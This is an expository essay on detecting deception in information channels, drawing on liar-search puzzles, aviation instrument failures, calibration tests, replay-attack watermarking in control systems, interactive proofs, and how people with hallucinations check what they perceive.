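No method can always identify one number out of a million in 24 yes-or-no questions if one answer may be a lie. Twenty-four answers can form about 16.8 million different sequences. Each number could produce 25 of these, one without a lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. Telling a million numbers apart would therefore take 25 million sequences, so some sequence would have to fit at least two numbers.

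For 16 objects and one lie, the same count gives exactly seven questions, since 16 × 8 = 2⁷. Whitty, in *The Asymptotic (Half) Liar Formula*, presents a scheme that achieves this. An equivalent version uses binary digits. Suppose that one of sixteen bridges, numbered 0 to 15, is sound, and a ferryman knows which. The walker writes each number as four binary digits, so that bridge 11 is 1011 (8 + 2 + 1). The sound bridge is number 11, and the ferryman lies in answer to question 3:

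| Question | True answer | His answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Is the first digit 1? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is the second digit 1? | No | No |
| 3. Is the third digit 1? | Yes | No |
| 4. Is the fourth digit 1? | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Do the first, second and third digits contain an odd number of 1s? | No | No |
| 6. Do the first, second and fourth? | No | No |
| 7. Do the first, third and fourth? | Yes | Yes |

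His first four answers give 1001, which would send her to bridge 9, but she checks them against the other three. The first three digits he gave, 1, 0 and 0, contain an odd number of 1s, but he answered no to question 5, so that check fails. The check on question 6 succeeds, and the check on question 7 fails. The third digit appears in questions 5 and 7 but not in 6, so he must have lied about it. She changes it to 1 and goes to bridge 11.

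If all three checks fail, he lied about the first digit, because it appears in all three. If only one check fails, he lied in answering question 5, 6 or 7. If none fails, he didn't lie.

She needs fewer questions because each of the last three tests several digits at once. *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) studies the case where the questioner can ask only about single digits. By its formulas, she would then need twelve questions if she fixed them all in advance, or nine if she could choose each one after hearing the previous answer.

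### How many lies a questioner can tolerate

A ferryman who may lie once in seven answers is fairly honest. Spencer and Winkler (1992) ask how large a share of lies a questioner can tolerate and still be certain of the truth, in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*. The answer depends on the rules:

| Rules of the game | Share of lies the questioner can tolerate |
| --- | --- |
| The liar sees all the questions before he answers any | Below 1/4 |
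| He answers each question before he hears the next | Below 1/3 |
| As above, and he must also stay within the limit after every answer | Below 1/2 |

Below these shares, the number of questions she needs grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of objects. Above them, she can't be sure of winning however many questions she asks, once there are enough objects. (With only two possibilities, such as sound and broken, repeating the question works up to one half under all three sets of rules.)

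The figure of 1/4 comes from the same trick as the four witnesses. If there are many objects, then however she chooses her questions, two of the objects will have the same true answers to about half of the questions or more. The liar answers those questions truthfully. On the rest, half of his answers fit one object and half fit the other. Whichever of the two is real, he has lied in at most about a quarter of his answers.

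If she can choose each question after hearing the last answer, she can concentrate on whatever is still in doubt, so he needs more lies. Lying in a third of his answers is enough, even with three bridges. Suppose he may lie in three out of nine answers. When a question separates one bridge from the other two, he gives the answer that fits the two, so each answer counts as a lie against at most one bridge. Once three lies count against a bridge, he gives it up and adds each further lie to whichever of the other two has fewer. Nine answers produce at most nine lies, and three of those count against the bridge he gave up. That leaves at most six for the other two, or three each, so she still can't exclude either.

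The third rule stops him from saving up his lies. If lies can never make up more than 40% of his answers so far, his first two answers have to be true, because one lie in two answers would be 50%. She can also keep repeating a question until one of the answers would break the rule. The Germans had no such protection from Garbo, who could send many true reports and keep his lies for the week when they mattered.

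*Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (2022) explains that questioning a liar is equivalent to sending a message over a line that an adversary can corrupt, if the sender can see what arrives. Elwyn Berlekamp found the limit of one third for that problem in 1964. Random errors are much easier to deal with. Even if an informant errs at random 40% of the time, the walker can become as confident as she likes by asking enough questions, though never completely certain.

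### A liar who describes something else

All of this assumes some limit on how often the informant lies. *Evil Demon Lab*, a classroom exercise on Descartes at California State University, Long Beach, removes that limit. One student plays a deity who controls everything another student can perceive, and they communicate only by text chat. The deity picks an object and tosses a coin to decide whether to be truthful or an evil deceiver. The perceiver may ask ten yes-or-no questions. To get the point, she must then correctly identify both the object and the kind of deity.

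The instructions advise the deceiver to pick a second object and describe that. Suppose the real object is a white candle. A deceiver who gave the false answer to every question would say that it was red, that it was green and that it was blue, and the perceiver would soon catch him. If he describes a bicycle instead, his answers are consistent, because they are the ones a truthful deity with a bicycle would give. Some are also true of the candle, for instance that somebody made it. Further questions would only give the perceiver a more detailed picture of the bicycle.

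If the players choose bicycles equally often as real objects and as decoys, ten answers describing a bicycle give her no evidence about the coin. Her best guess is that the deity is truthful and the object is a bicycle. This guess wins at most half the time, because if he is lying, she can't work out from answers about a bicycle that the object is a candle.

Consistency is good evidence against a careless liar or a broken instrument, but not against someone who has prepared a complete story. To detect that kind of deception, the perceiver needs a check the deceiver doesn't control, such as asking a question whose answer she already knows or observing the object through another channel.

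### Why pilots lose control in cloud

Pilots flying in cloud can check their sense of balance, which deceives them there, against the instrument panel. Each inner ear contains three fluid-filled canals that detect rotation. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind, and the person feels the turn. If the turn continues steadily, the fluid catches up and the feeling fades, so a pilot in a long left turn feels that he is flying straight. When he levels the wings, the fluid keeps moving for a while, and he feels that he is turning right. If the aircraft rolls slowly enough, he doesn't feel the roll.

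Other organs in the inner ear sense which way is down, but they can't distinguish gravity from acceleration. In a well-balanced turn, the combined force presses the pilot straight into his seat, exactly as gravity does in level flight. On a clear day he sees the horizon tilt and corrects the turn without thinking about it, but in cloud he can't see the horizon.

Assuming the opposite of what he feels would not help the pilot. If he feels that he is flying straight, he would conclude that he is turning, but not which way or how steeply. If he feels a right turn just after levelling the wings, he would conclude that he is turning left, when he is really flying straight. And at the start of a quick roll, what he feels is correct. The same sensation can accompany different states, depending on how the aircraft has moved over the last minute, so he can't work out the true state from the sensation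 alone.

*180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954), the standard study of what happens next, tested whether a short course could teach pilots without instrument training to turn round and fly back out of cloud. The twenty volunteers at the University of Illinois, aged 19 to 60, had never flown by instruments. On the first flight, each pilot tried to keep control while wearing blue goggles behind amber windows, which blocked the view outside but not the instruments.

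None of the twenty pilots managed it for long. One pulled the nose up until the aircraft was close to stalling, and the other nineteen went into a *graveyard spiral*. The aircraft begins to turn, perhaps because of a gust, and the pilot doesn't notice or doesn't correct it. As the aircraft banks more steeply, its nose drops and it speeds up. The pilot sees the speed rising and pulls back on the controls, which is how he would normally slow down. But in a steep bank, pulling back tightens the turn. The nose drops further, the speed rises again, and he pulls harder.

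The pilots took an average of 178 seconds to reach what Bryan and colleagues call an "incipient dangerous" condition, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees or a speed above normal fast cruise. The instructor then had the pilot take off the goggles and look, and recovered the aircraft. Times ranged from 20 seconds to eight minutes, and seven of the pilots lasted 65 seconds or less. The exact average doesn't mean much, because the study tested only twenty people in one type of aircraft, which the researchers chose for its difficulty. But all twenty failed, which is strong evidence that untrained pilots can't rely on their sense of balance.

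The pilots also had good evidence in front of them when they failed. The researchers had covered the artificial horizon and two other instruments, but the *turn needle*, which shows whether the aircraft is turning, was visible and working. An untrained pilot doesn't know which instrument to watch, and watching the wrong one can be as bad as watching none. Some pilots in cloud stare at the airspeed indicator or the altimeter, whose readings lag behind the aircraft's movements. They then correct for what the aircraft was doing a moment ago, which leads to the increasingly violent climbs and dives that Bryan and colleagues call the "roller coaster".

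The course taught the pilots to take their hands off the main controls, let the aircraft's own stability settle it, and keep the turn needle centred with their feet. Bryan and colleagues thought that letting go was psychologically the hardest step and in many ways the most important. After training, the pilots flew three tests each, and 59 of the 60 succeeded. In the failed test, the pilot forgot to reset the power and sank to about 100 feet above the ground before the instructor pointed it out. The average pilot spent about two hours in total flying under the goggles.

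At the end of the course, the researchers invited the pilots to try any method they thought might be better. Two of them tried to smooth out the aircraft's rocking by hand. Even after the training, the corrections that felt right to them came at the wrong moments and made the rocking worse, and they quickly let go of the controls again.

### One wrong reading among several

Even a trained crew can choose the wrong instrument when two disagree. On 6 February 1996, a Boeing 757 operated by the Turkish airline Birgenair took off from Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic. An aircraft measures its airspeed by comparing the pressure in a forward-facing *pitot tube* with the pressure of the still air outside, measured through openings called *static ports*. The captain's pitot tube had become blocked, probably by mud or debris from an insect, while the aircraft stood on the ground for about twenty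 days.

As the aircraft climbed, the outside pressure fell but the pressure in the blocked tube didn't, so the captain's indicated airspeed kept rising. The altitude determined the size of the error. The captain had noticed during the take-off run that his indicator wasn't working, but after lift-off he said it had started working. He then switched on the autopilot, which used his airspeed reading and raised the nose to slow the aircraft.

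JIAA's *Final Aviation Accident Report Birgenair Flight ALW-301*, by the Dominican accident investigators, lists five displays that the crew could have compared. At the moment the first officer spoke up, they stood as follows:

| Display | Reading |
| --- | --- |
| Captain's airspeed | 327 knots |
| First officer's airspeed | 200 knots and falling |
| Standby airspeed | Not recorded, but both pilots called it correct |
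| Two displays of speed over the ground | About 212 knots |

The investigators concluded that the first officer's airspeed reading was right, but the captain had said, "Both of them are wrong, what can we do?" and asked for a check of the circuit breakers. A disagreement between two indicators shows only that at least one is wrong. To find out which, he could have used a third, the standby indicator. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 757-200*, all three airspeed displays had independent pitot tubes and static ports. Ground speed differs from airspeed because of the wind, but light winds like those at the airport could not explain a gap of more than 100 knots between the two.

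The crew never compared the three airspeed readings. Soon a warning sounded that the aircraft was flying too fast. The system derived this warning from the captain's airspeed reading, so it couldn't independently confirm that reading. The captain ordered the circuit breaker pulled to silence it. A little over a minute after the first officer's remark about his airspeed, the control column began to shake, correctly warning of a stall. This warning was based on a separate measurement, the angle at which the wings met the air. The two warnings called for opposite responses. According to the FAA account, the crew were confused by them and apparently unaware that the stall warning didn't depend on airspeed. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

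Even a pilot who notices which indicators agree may not trust them. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes another flight on which the first officer's airspeed reading matched the standby indicator. He could also see that the nose was unusually high, which fitted a low speed. He still came to doubt his own instruments and asked the captain to take over. The aircraft stalled before the captain began to recover it.

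### Several readings from one blocked source

Eight months after the Birgenair accident, the crew of another Boeing 757 did ask for outside help. Aeroperú flight 603 left Lima at night on 2 October 1996. Maintenance staff had cleaned the aircraft and left tape over some of its static ports. These ports supply the altimeters and vertical speed indicators as well as the airspeed indicators, so all three gave false readings. The pilots noticed straight after take-off, declared an emergency, and asked the controller for their altitude.

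The pilots asked the controller for their altitude to check their altimeter, and his figure matched it. But Fear of Landing's *"It must be fictitious!" Aeroperu 603* explains that his radar did not measure altitude. It displayed the altitude sent by the aircraft's own transponder, which relied on the same blocked static system as the altimeter, so the match was not independent confirmation.

The summary of the official investigation in *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996* shows the harm this did. As the aircraft descended over the sea, it repeatedly sounded a warning that it was too low. The captain thought the warnings were false because they contradicted his altimeter, which the controller had confirmed several times. The first officer was less sure but didn't press the point hard enough. The aircraft hit the water 29 minutes after take-off, bounced, and crashed seconds later,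 killing all 70 people on board. The captain's altimeter showed 9,500 feet at the time of the crash, according to the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database.

The altimeters and the controller all depended on the static ports, so they amounted to one source, though the captain may have counted them separately. The warnings agreed with a second source, the radio altimeters, which were working and which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the surface below. The crew had a reason to prefer this second source, because they had known since take-off that something was wrong with the first.

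The controller's radar could not check the crew's altitude, but it did give them independent evidence of their speed. Radar calculates an aircraft's speed over the ground from how far it moves between sweeps, without using the aircraft's instruments. When the crew reported an airspeed of 370 knots, the controller replied that their ground speed was 220.

Separate equipment doesn't guarantee independence either. The 757 has separate static sources so that one fault won't affect all the instruments, but in one case a cleaning job affected them all. Similarly, a second inspection doesn't give a used-car buyer an independent check if the dealer controls the inspector.

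### What shared causes do to agreement

Suppose the walker and the two strangers all say that the bridge looks sound. If each of them has a separate one-in-five chance of inversion, her credence that it is sound should rise to 97%. Now suppose the possible inversion has a shared cause, because all three drank from a spring that has a one-in-five chance of having inverted the vision of everyone who used it. Their agreement then shows that their eyes are not very noisy, but not whether they are inverted. Her credence should be only 80%, compared with 77% from her own eye alone. Agreement from a hundred more people who drank from the spring should not raise it above 80%, so one person who drank elsewhere would help her more.

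People make this mistake with written sources too, as they have with the Illinois experiment. The FAA pamphlet *178 Seconds to Live* presents the average time to a dangerous attitude as the time an untrained pilot can expect to live in bad weather. The Government of Canada's *178 seconds* repeats the story in nearly the same words and tells pilots who lose sight of the ground to start counting down. Wood's *VFR into IMC deadly for GA pilots in under three minutes* (2025) reports that untrained pilots lose control "within 178 seconds" and credits a 2003 University of Illinois study, though the figure and the university match the 1954 experiment.

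The 178-second figure comes from twenty pilots in one type of aircraft, but a pilot who came across all three sources might think that two governments and a recent study had each confirmed it. The repetition also hides the error, since ten of the twenty pilots lasted longer than 178 seconds and nobody died.

AVweb's *Surviving VFR into IMC* traced the figure back to the original report and found that the experiment had nothing to do with how long pilots live. It raises the possibility that teaching the figure has caused deaths, because a frightened pilot who believes he has 178 seconds left may give up instead of doing what he must to survive.

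## Testing whether a channel tells the truth

If everyone at the bridge drank from the same spring, the walker can't find out whether their eyes are inverted by asking more people there. She can check by looking back at a bridge she already knows is sound, such as a small footbridge she has just walked over.

### Checking the eye against known cases

To *calibrate* a channel is to compare its signals with cases whose state the agent already knows. If the footbridge looks sound, this favours a normal eye over an inverted one by 19 to 1 (95% against 5%). An agent that started with d = 1/2 should now put the probability of inversion at 1/20, or 5%. If a second known bridge also looks the way it should, the odds become 361 to 1, and the probability of inversion falls to about 0.3%. (A second look at the same footbridge would count for less, since a trick of the light might affect both looks.)

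The comparison still works if she is only fairly sure of the answer. Her stick is right 90% of the time. A normal eye would agree with it 86% of the time and an inverted eye 14% of the time, so each agreement favours a normal eye by about 6 to 1. Starting from d = 1/2, the probability of inversion falls to 14% after one agreement and 2.6% after two.

A useless eye takes more tests to rule out than an inverted one. A useless eye is right half the time, so one correct reading favours a normal eye, which is right 95% of the time, by only 1.9 to 1. After two correct readings the odds are 3.6 to 1, and she needs five to get past 19 to 1. She should also include a bridge she knows is broken, because an eye that sees every bridge as sound would pass every test on sound bridges.

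*Formalizing Deception*, a post on LessWrong, applies the same idea to people. A police officer questions a series of suspects, each as likely to be guilty as innocent, and learns after each one whether she made the right decision. She should improve with practice, but only if guilty suspects behave differently from innocent ones. Where their behaviour overlaps, even a perfect reasoner will make mistakes.

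The officer may also learn from coincidences. In the post's example, every guilty suspect so far happens to have yawned and scratched his ear. Such coincidences are likely when she tracks many habits. Suppose she tracks 1,000 irrelevant ones, and each suspect shows each habit with probability 1/2, independently of the others. After ten suspects, there is a 62% chance that at least one habit has matched guilt perfectly. The walker is less likely to be misled this way because she is testing only one pattern, which she had in mind before she looked.

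### What a test is worth

Suppose a perfect test would tell the walker which kind of eye she has. She could then trust a normal eye or reverse an inverted one, and either would earn her 4.5 on average at the next bridge. Without the test, she does best to trust her eye if d is below 1/2, which earns 4.5(1 − 2d), and to reverse it if d is above 1/2, which earns 4.5(2d − 1). The test is worth the difference:

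4.5 − 4.5(1 − 2d) = 9d, if d is at most 1/2

4.5 − 4.5(2d − 1) = 9(1 − d), if d is at least 1/2

In both cases this is 9 times the smaller of d and 1 − d. She loses 9 by treating her eye the wrong way, because that earns −4.5 instead of 4.5. The smaller of d and 1 − d is the probability that she would make this mistake without the test.

| Probability of inversion (d) | Best average without a test | Worth of a perfect test | Worth of one look at a known bridge |
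| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.05 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

A test is worth the most at d = 1/2, where the agent's guess about its eye is as likely to be wrong as right. Beyond that point, the test's value falls as the agent's suspicion grows. An agent that is certain its eye is inverted has no use for a test, because it already knows to reverse what it sees.

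The last column is for the footbridge, which is an imperfect test because even a normal eye misreads it 5% of the time. At d = 0.05, looking at it is worth nothing. If the footbridge looked broken, her credence in inversion would rise to exactly 1/2, which still wouldn't give her a reason to reverse her eye. She would need to be ready to look at more than one known bridge. (These figures are for a single crossing. If she has ten bridges ahead of her, a test could be worth up to ten times as much.)

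### Deceivers who behave well when tested

Calibration assumes that the channel works the same way during the test as afterwards. This is safe to assume about a faulty eye, but not about an enemy who controls how bridges look. He knows that she has just walked over the footbridge, so he shows it to her accurately. An honest channel would do the same, so the result should leave her exactly as suspicious as before. If she instead counts each accurate result as 19 to 1 evidence that the channel is honest, two footbridges will take her from even odds to 99.7% sure of it, when he is about to use it to deceive her.

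Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while the cars drove on ordinary roads.

The walker can likewise use tests that her enemy can't tell from real crossings. A friend could secretly inspect randomly chosen bridges on her route, and she could later compare his findings with what she saw. The enemy doesn't know which bridges these are, so he can't behave differently there, and they are a fair sample of the route. If he lies half the time, he has only a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such tests. If he lies at one bridge in twenty, he has a 60% chance of passing ten, but he lies so rarely that she still gains by trusting him.

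The stakes in the tests also have to match those at the real crossings. An enemy who tells the truth at ditches and lies at ravines will pass every secret test at a ditch. To catch him, the friend has to climb down into some ravines, which is more trouble and is presumably why people so often test on cases that don't matter. She also has to keep testing after a good run of results, because they only show how the enemy behaved while he might have been caught. If he finds out that the inspections have ended, he can start lying again.

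### Secret random probes

Engineers who run power stations and factories have to consider attackers who replay real sensor readings instead of inventing false ones. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes an attacker who records the readings while the plant is running normally, then plays them back to the operators while sending harmful commands to the machinery. Checking the readings for consistency doesn't help, because the recorded readings are consistent. According to *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024), the victim never notices the attack if the system is undefended.

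The control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009). Engineers now call it a *physical watermark*, and it has four steps:

1. The controller works out the command it would normally send, such as how far to open a valve.
2. It adds a small random amount that the attacker doesn't know.
3. It uses a model of the plant to predict how the sensor readings should respond to this amount.
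4. It looks for that response in the readings. A recording contains only the responses to old random amounts, so it won't match the new ones.

A guard who watches a corridor through a camera can use a simple test to check whether the feed is live or recorded. Every minute she tosses a coin and switches the corridor light on for heads and off for tails. A recording would match each toss with probability 1/2, so it would have less than one chance in a thousand of matching ten in a row.

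In a real plant, random disturbances partly hide the response. Suppose each random amount moves a reading up or down by 1 unit, and the ordinary noise in the readings has a standard deviation of 5. After about 400 readings, the operators can tell a live signal from a recording with roughly a 2% chance of error either way. If they double the size of the random amounts, they need only about 100 readings. But larger amounts also disturb the plant more, so it runs less well. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) look for the best trade-off between running the plant well and detecting attacks in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*. Other researchers have changed the form of the added disturbance. The 2024 paper adds a randomly delayed copy of the controller's own estimate of the plant's state, and *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems*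 (2017) drops some commands at random.

The defence fails if the attacker can read or predict the random amounts and knows how the plant responds to them, because he can then add the right response to his recording. The random amounts have to stay secret even if the plant's workings are secret, since an attacker who watches the plant for long enough may still learn how it works.

The operators also need a good model of their own plant, or they won't know what response to look for. Liu and colleagues give a method for operators who start without one. It estimates how the plant works while improving the watermark, and they prove that it converges on the best design. But operators can only learn how a plant behaves from genuine readings, and if the attacker is already replaying a recording, the data contain no true response to learn from.

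A watermark shows that a signal is live, but not that it is accurate. Suppose a bathroom scale always reads three kilograms too heavy. If you stepped on it holding a random number of one-kilogram weights as a watermark, the reading would rise by the right amount every time but still be three kilograms too high. An attacker can create the same undetected error by adding a constant to the real readings.

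The random action must also affect the thing in question. The guard can use her light to detect a looped recording of the corridor, but not to learn anything about the room next door. The walker has no switch that would make a safe bridge look different from a broken one. She could throw a heavy stone onto it, but that would test the bridge rather than her senses, and she would still have to see or hear what happens.

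### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

In all these tests the agent knows beforehand what the right answer looks like. She can also use questions she can't answer herself, as long as she can check the answers. A jigsaw puzzle can take an evening to solve, but anyone can see at a glance whether the solution is right. A more extreme example is finding the *prime factors* of a large number, the primes that multiply together to make it. If the number has several hundred digits, finding them can be beyond every computer in the world, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy.

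People who take the drug DMT sometimes meet what appear to be intelligent beings in another world, and many are convinced afterwards that that world is real. In *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality* (2006), the computer scientist Marko Rodriguez proposes a way to test this seemingly untestable claim. The subject memorises a large number before taking the drug, then has about five minutes to ask the beings for its prime factors and bring back one of the factors. One is enough if the number has only two, because dividing by it gives the other.

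He adds two variations. To test whether the world persists between visits, the subject asks the beings to keep the answer until the next dose. To test whether different people visit the same world, one person gives the beings the number, and another, who has never seen it, tries to get a factor from them.

Rodriguez's numbers are too small. He wants people to be able to remember them while heavily drugged, so he suggests numbers of five to seven digits, such as 23,467. But that is 31 × 757, and anyone can find the 31 by dividing by each prime in turn, since it is only the eleventh prime. He also prints the factors of his examples, so a subject who had read the paper might remember them.

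*DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate*, a page on Gwern.net, works out what a convincing factoring test would need. It recommends a number of about 800 digits, because researchers factored a 232-digit (768-bit) number in 2009 with about 2,000 years of computer time. It estimates that memorising 800 digits would take about 30 hours of practice. A 400-digit number would be easier, since the subject would only have to bring back a factor of about 200 digits. The page puts the cost of a few attempts at less than $1,000 in 2015 prices, and calls the figures discouraging.

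The page also rules out the RSA numbers, which a security company published as a public challenge, although some of them have never been factored. A correct answer would only suggest that someone had stolen the solution or hacked a computer. Suppose you think a leak is 10,000 times as likely as real beings. Either would produce the right factors, so by Bayes's rule, the leak is still 10,000 times as likely after you receive them. The experimenter needs a number whose factors nobody has. He also has to prove to others that he didn't make it by multiplying two primes he had chosen, so he should generate it by a rule that anyone can repeat. Half of all numbers generated that way are even, and an answer of 2 would not be evidence of real beings, so the subject would have to bring back a large factor.

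A correct answer to a proper version of the test would show that something had done a calculation the subject could not do in an ordinary state of mind. Rodriguez accepts that the subject's own brain could have done it, if the drug expands its mathematical powers. His two-person version makes that less likely, because the second person never sees the number. Even if the beings were real, a correct answer would show only that they can factor numbers, not that they are truthful about anything the subject can't check.

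A wrong answer, or none, would show even less. The beings might not understand the question, and the subject might forget to ask it or forget the answer before the experience ends. Qualia Computing (2022), a blog about unusual states of consciousness, mentions that Andrew Zuckerman has made the experiment easy to try, but gives no result.

Factoring requires only one question and one answer. In the 1980s, computer scientists including Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed *interactive proofs*, in which a weak questioner checks a claim by questioning a much more powerful partner she doesn't trust. An honest partner can convince her of a true claim, but any partner, however clever, has only a very small chance of convincing her of a false one.

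In a standard illustration, a colour-blind questioner holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that they have different colours. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, and he has less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, she can be almost certain that the colours differ without having to trust him, as long as she hid the coin from him.

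Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that such conversations can settle any question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an impractically long time. But these are all questions that calculation alone can settle. Finding out whether the bridge is sound requires evidence about the bridge itself, and a stranger who can factor enormous numbers may still lie about its condition.

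### How people check their hallucinations

People who hallucinate have to test their senses in ordinary life, which psychologists call *reality testing*. Knowing about a distortion can be enough to correct for it. In *Introspective inference counteracts perceptual distortion*, Mihali, Broeker and colleagues (2023) had healthy volunteers watch a spiral turning anticlockwise, which makes whatever they look at next seem to turn clockwise. The volunteers then saw a second spiral and reported either which way it seemed to turn or which way they believed it was really turning. They knew about the illusion beforehand but got no feedback during the task. In both experiments, each with 22 people, their beliefs were less biased than what they saw. In the second experiment, which used eye tracking to make sure nobody looked away, they tended to correct in the right direction but by too much.

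Someone who sees a stranger in the living room has a harder problem, because there may be no constant error to subtract. *Ursachen visueller Halluzinationen bei der Parkinson-Krankheit* (Diederich, 2021), a review of the causes of visual hallucinations in Parkinson's disease, describes what patients do. Some turn on a light or go closer and look again. Others prod the figure with a stick, or speak to it and are reassured when it doesn't reply. Many ask their partner, "Do you see this too?"

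Using a second sense is a good check for people with Parkinson's disease, because hallucinations that involve several senses at once are fairly rare in the disease. A real visitor would almost certainly block a stick held out to touch them, while a hallucinated one usually wouldn't. The test is much less useful for someone whose hallucinations regularly include touch or sound.

Kody Green, who has schizophrenia and makes videos about living with it, uses his phone and his dog to check whether what he sees is real. According to the Daily Dot, he says he points the phone's camera at what he sees, because his hallucinations don't appear on the screen. He has also trained his dog, Luna, to greet people on command. In Newsweek's *How Service Dog Helps Man With Schizophrenia During Hallucinations*, he explains that if she greets the person, he knows someone is there, and if she sits down and looks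 up at him, he knows he is hallucinating. Psychiatric News describes a similar check that relies on a dog's natural behaviour. Someone who hears a crowd of abusive voices can look at his dog, and if it is asleep beside him, the voices are probably not real.

Green says that during one such hallucination he believed he was talking to another person. If he had checked only when he felt suspicious, he would have missed it. Giving the dog the same command whenever he meets someone would also catch the hallucinations that convince him.

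Checking with a camera doesn't work for everyone. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost some of their sight see things that aren't there. One of the veterans in *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome* sees tiny men and women walking along his television screen, inside the picture, so he could hardly rely on a phone's screen to show him what is real. In another check the paper describes, a passenger asks the driver about people who seem to be crossing in front of the car, and the driver says no one is there.

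Asking another person can fail because the conversation may itself be part of the experience. *To be or not to be hallucinating* discusses how to tell hallucinations from the dreamlike images people see as they fall asleep or wake up. It recommends that the other person confirm later that the conversation happened, because the sleeper may have dreamt it or talked in his sleep.

There is little evidence about how well any of these checks work. Diederich found only two studies of how Parkinson's patients cope with visual hallucinations. Between 53% and 78% of patients used some strategy, but these figures include those who only talked about their fears, and they don't measure how often a check gave the right answer. Neither study compared patients who used a strategy with similar patients who didn't. *Virtual reality for visions (VRV)* (Dudley, Sargeant and colleagues, 2026) reports that no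 psychological treatment has proven benefits for visual hallucinations in psychosis. Patients say they can't trust their own eyes, and some are frightened even when they know that what they see isn't real.

Some people don't seem to need a check. *Epidemiology and phenomenology of the Charles Bonnet syndrome in low-vision patients* reports that almost half of the 13 patients recognised at first sight that the images were unreal, while the same number did not.

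The best evidence for testing comes from research on delusions, which are false beliefs rather than false perceptions. *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions* describes a trial of 30 people who believed that others meant to harm them. All of them entered virtual situations they feared. One randomly assigned group actively tested the belief by giving up their usual safety precautions, while the other simply stayed in the situations. Average conviction in the delusion fell from 79.8% to 46.5% in the group that tested it, and from 78.5% to 67.6% in the other. The groups were small, and the final ratings were taken at the end of a single session. But the difference makes sense, because someone who takes precautions and comes to no harm can credit the precautions, so she learns little about whether anyone meant to hurt her.

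### What every test needs

If a deceiver controls everything that happens in a test, he can make a false channel pass as often as a truthful one. The agent's credence that the channel is truthful then stays the same, no matter how many tests she runs or how clever they are.

For each test, she can ask what the deceiver would have to control to fake a pass. To fake the footbridge, he would need to control her sense of touch or her memory of crossing it. To beat the friend who secretly inspects bridges, he would have to find out which ones the friend has visited, or corrupt the friend. He can beat the coin and the light by seeing the coin. To beat a factoring question, he needs enough computing power to answer it or a way to interfere with her multiplication.

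Most real deceivers control only some of what their target can check. A used-car dealer can't change a buyer's memory, and a man who replays old camera footage to a guard can't see a coin she keeps in her hand. A dream can supply both a bystander and his answers, but it presumably can't find the factors of a 400-digit number. It might still make the dreamer feel that she had multiplied two numbers and got the right result. Descartes's demon could do this too, and she has no test left against a deceiver who can interfere with her arithmetic.

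## Whether the belief in deception undermines itself

An agent can suspect total deception without having any way to test for it. But it must have got the suspicion from somewhere, and if it got it by looking and listening, the suspicion seems to count against itself:

1. The agent believes that its senses deceive it because it has evidence that they do.
2. All of that evidence came through its senses.
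3. Evidence from deceiving senses is worthless.
4. So if the belief is true, the agent has no good reason to hold it.

This doesn't show that the belief is false. A dreamer may dream that a doctor tells him he is asleep. If he believes the doctor, he is right, but only by luck.

Suspicions about a single sense mostly escape the argument, because the evidence for them came partly from other senses or from memory. Suppose the walker thinks her eye is inverted because the footbridge looks broken although she has just felt it hold her weight. If her eye really is inverted, her touch and memory still support that belief. If she decides that they deceive her too, she has no reason left to think the footbridge held, and so no reason to doubt her eye. She can't rely on her senses and memory to establish that all of them always deceive her.

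People often suspect deception because two of their senses disagree, but this disagreement is evidence against total deception. If a bridge looks sound but feels broken, either sight or touch is right about it, because the bridge must be either sound or broken.

### Doubt without a positive belief

A sceptic could reply that he never needed to trust the evidence. He assumed that his senses were reliable only for the sake of argument. He then learned through them that they weren't, so he dropped the assumption. This is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by deriving something impossible from it.

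The reply works, but it proves less than the sceptic believed. Suppose a notebook contains the entry "Most of the entries in this notebook are false". The entries can't all be true, because then this one would be true and most of them would be false. So at least one entry is false, but it may be the only one, and the reader has learned nothing about which of the others to believe.

The sceptic is likewise left with a doubt about his senses and no belief about what the world is really like. This doubt was enough for Descartes, who wanted to set his opinions aside. It gives the walker a reason to give less weight to what she sees, but no reason to think that a bridge that looks sound is broken.

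### Boltzmann brains

The physicist Sean Carroll makes a similar objection to a belief about cosmology. A *Boltzmann brain* is a conscious observer that forms when matter comes together in the right way by chance. According to some models of the universe, Boltzmann brains far outnumber ordinary people, and a great many have exactly your experiences and apparent memories. If you accept such a model, it seems you should think you are probably a Boltzmann brain. But if you are one, your memories of learning physics formed at random, and you have no reason to accept the model.

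In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), Carroll calls such theories *cognitively unstable* and argues that they can't be both true and justifiably believed. He doesn't claim that observations rule them out, since a brain could form at random with a memory of looking at the stars twice and finding them unchanged.

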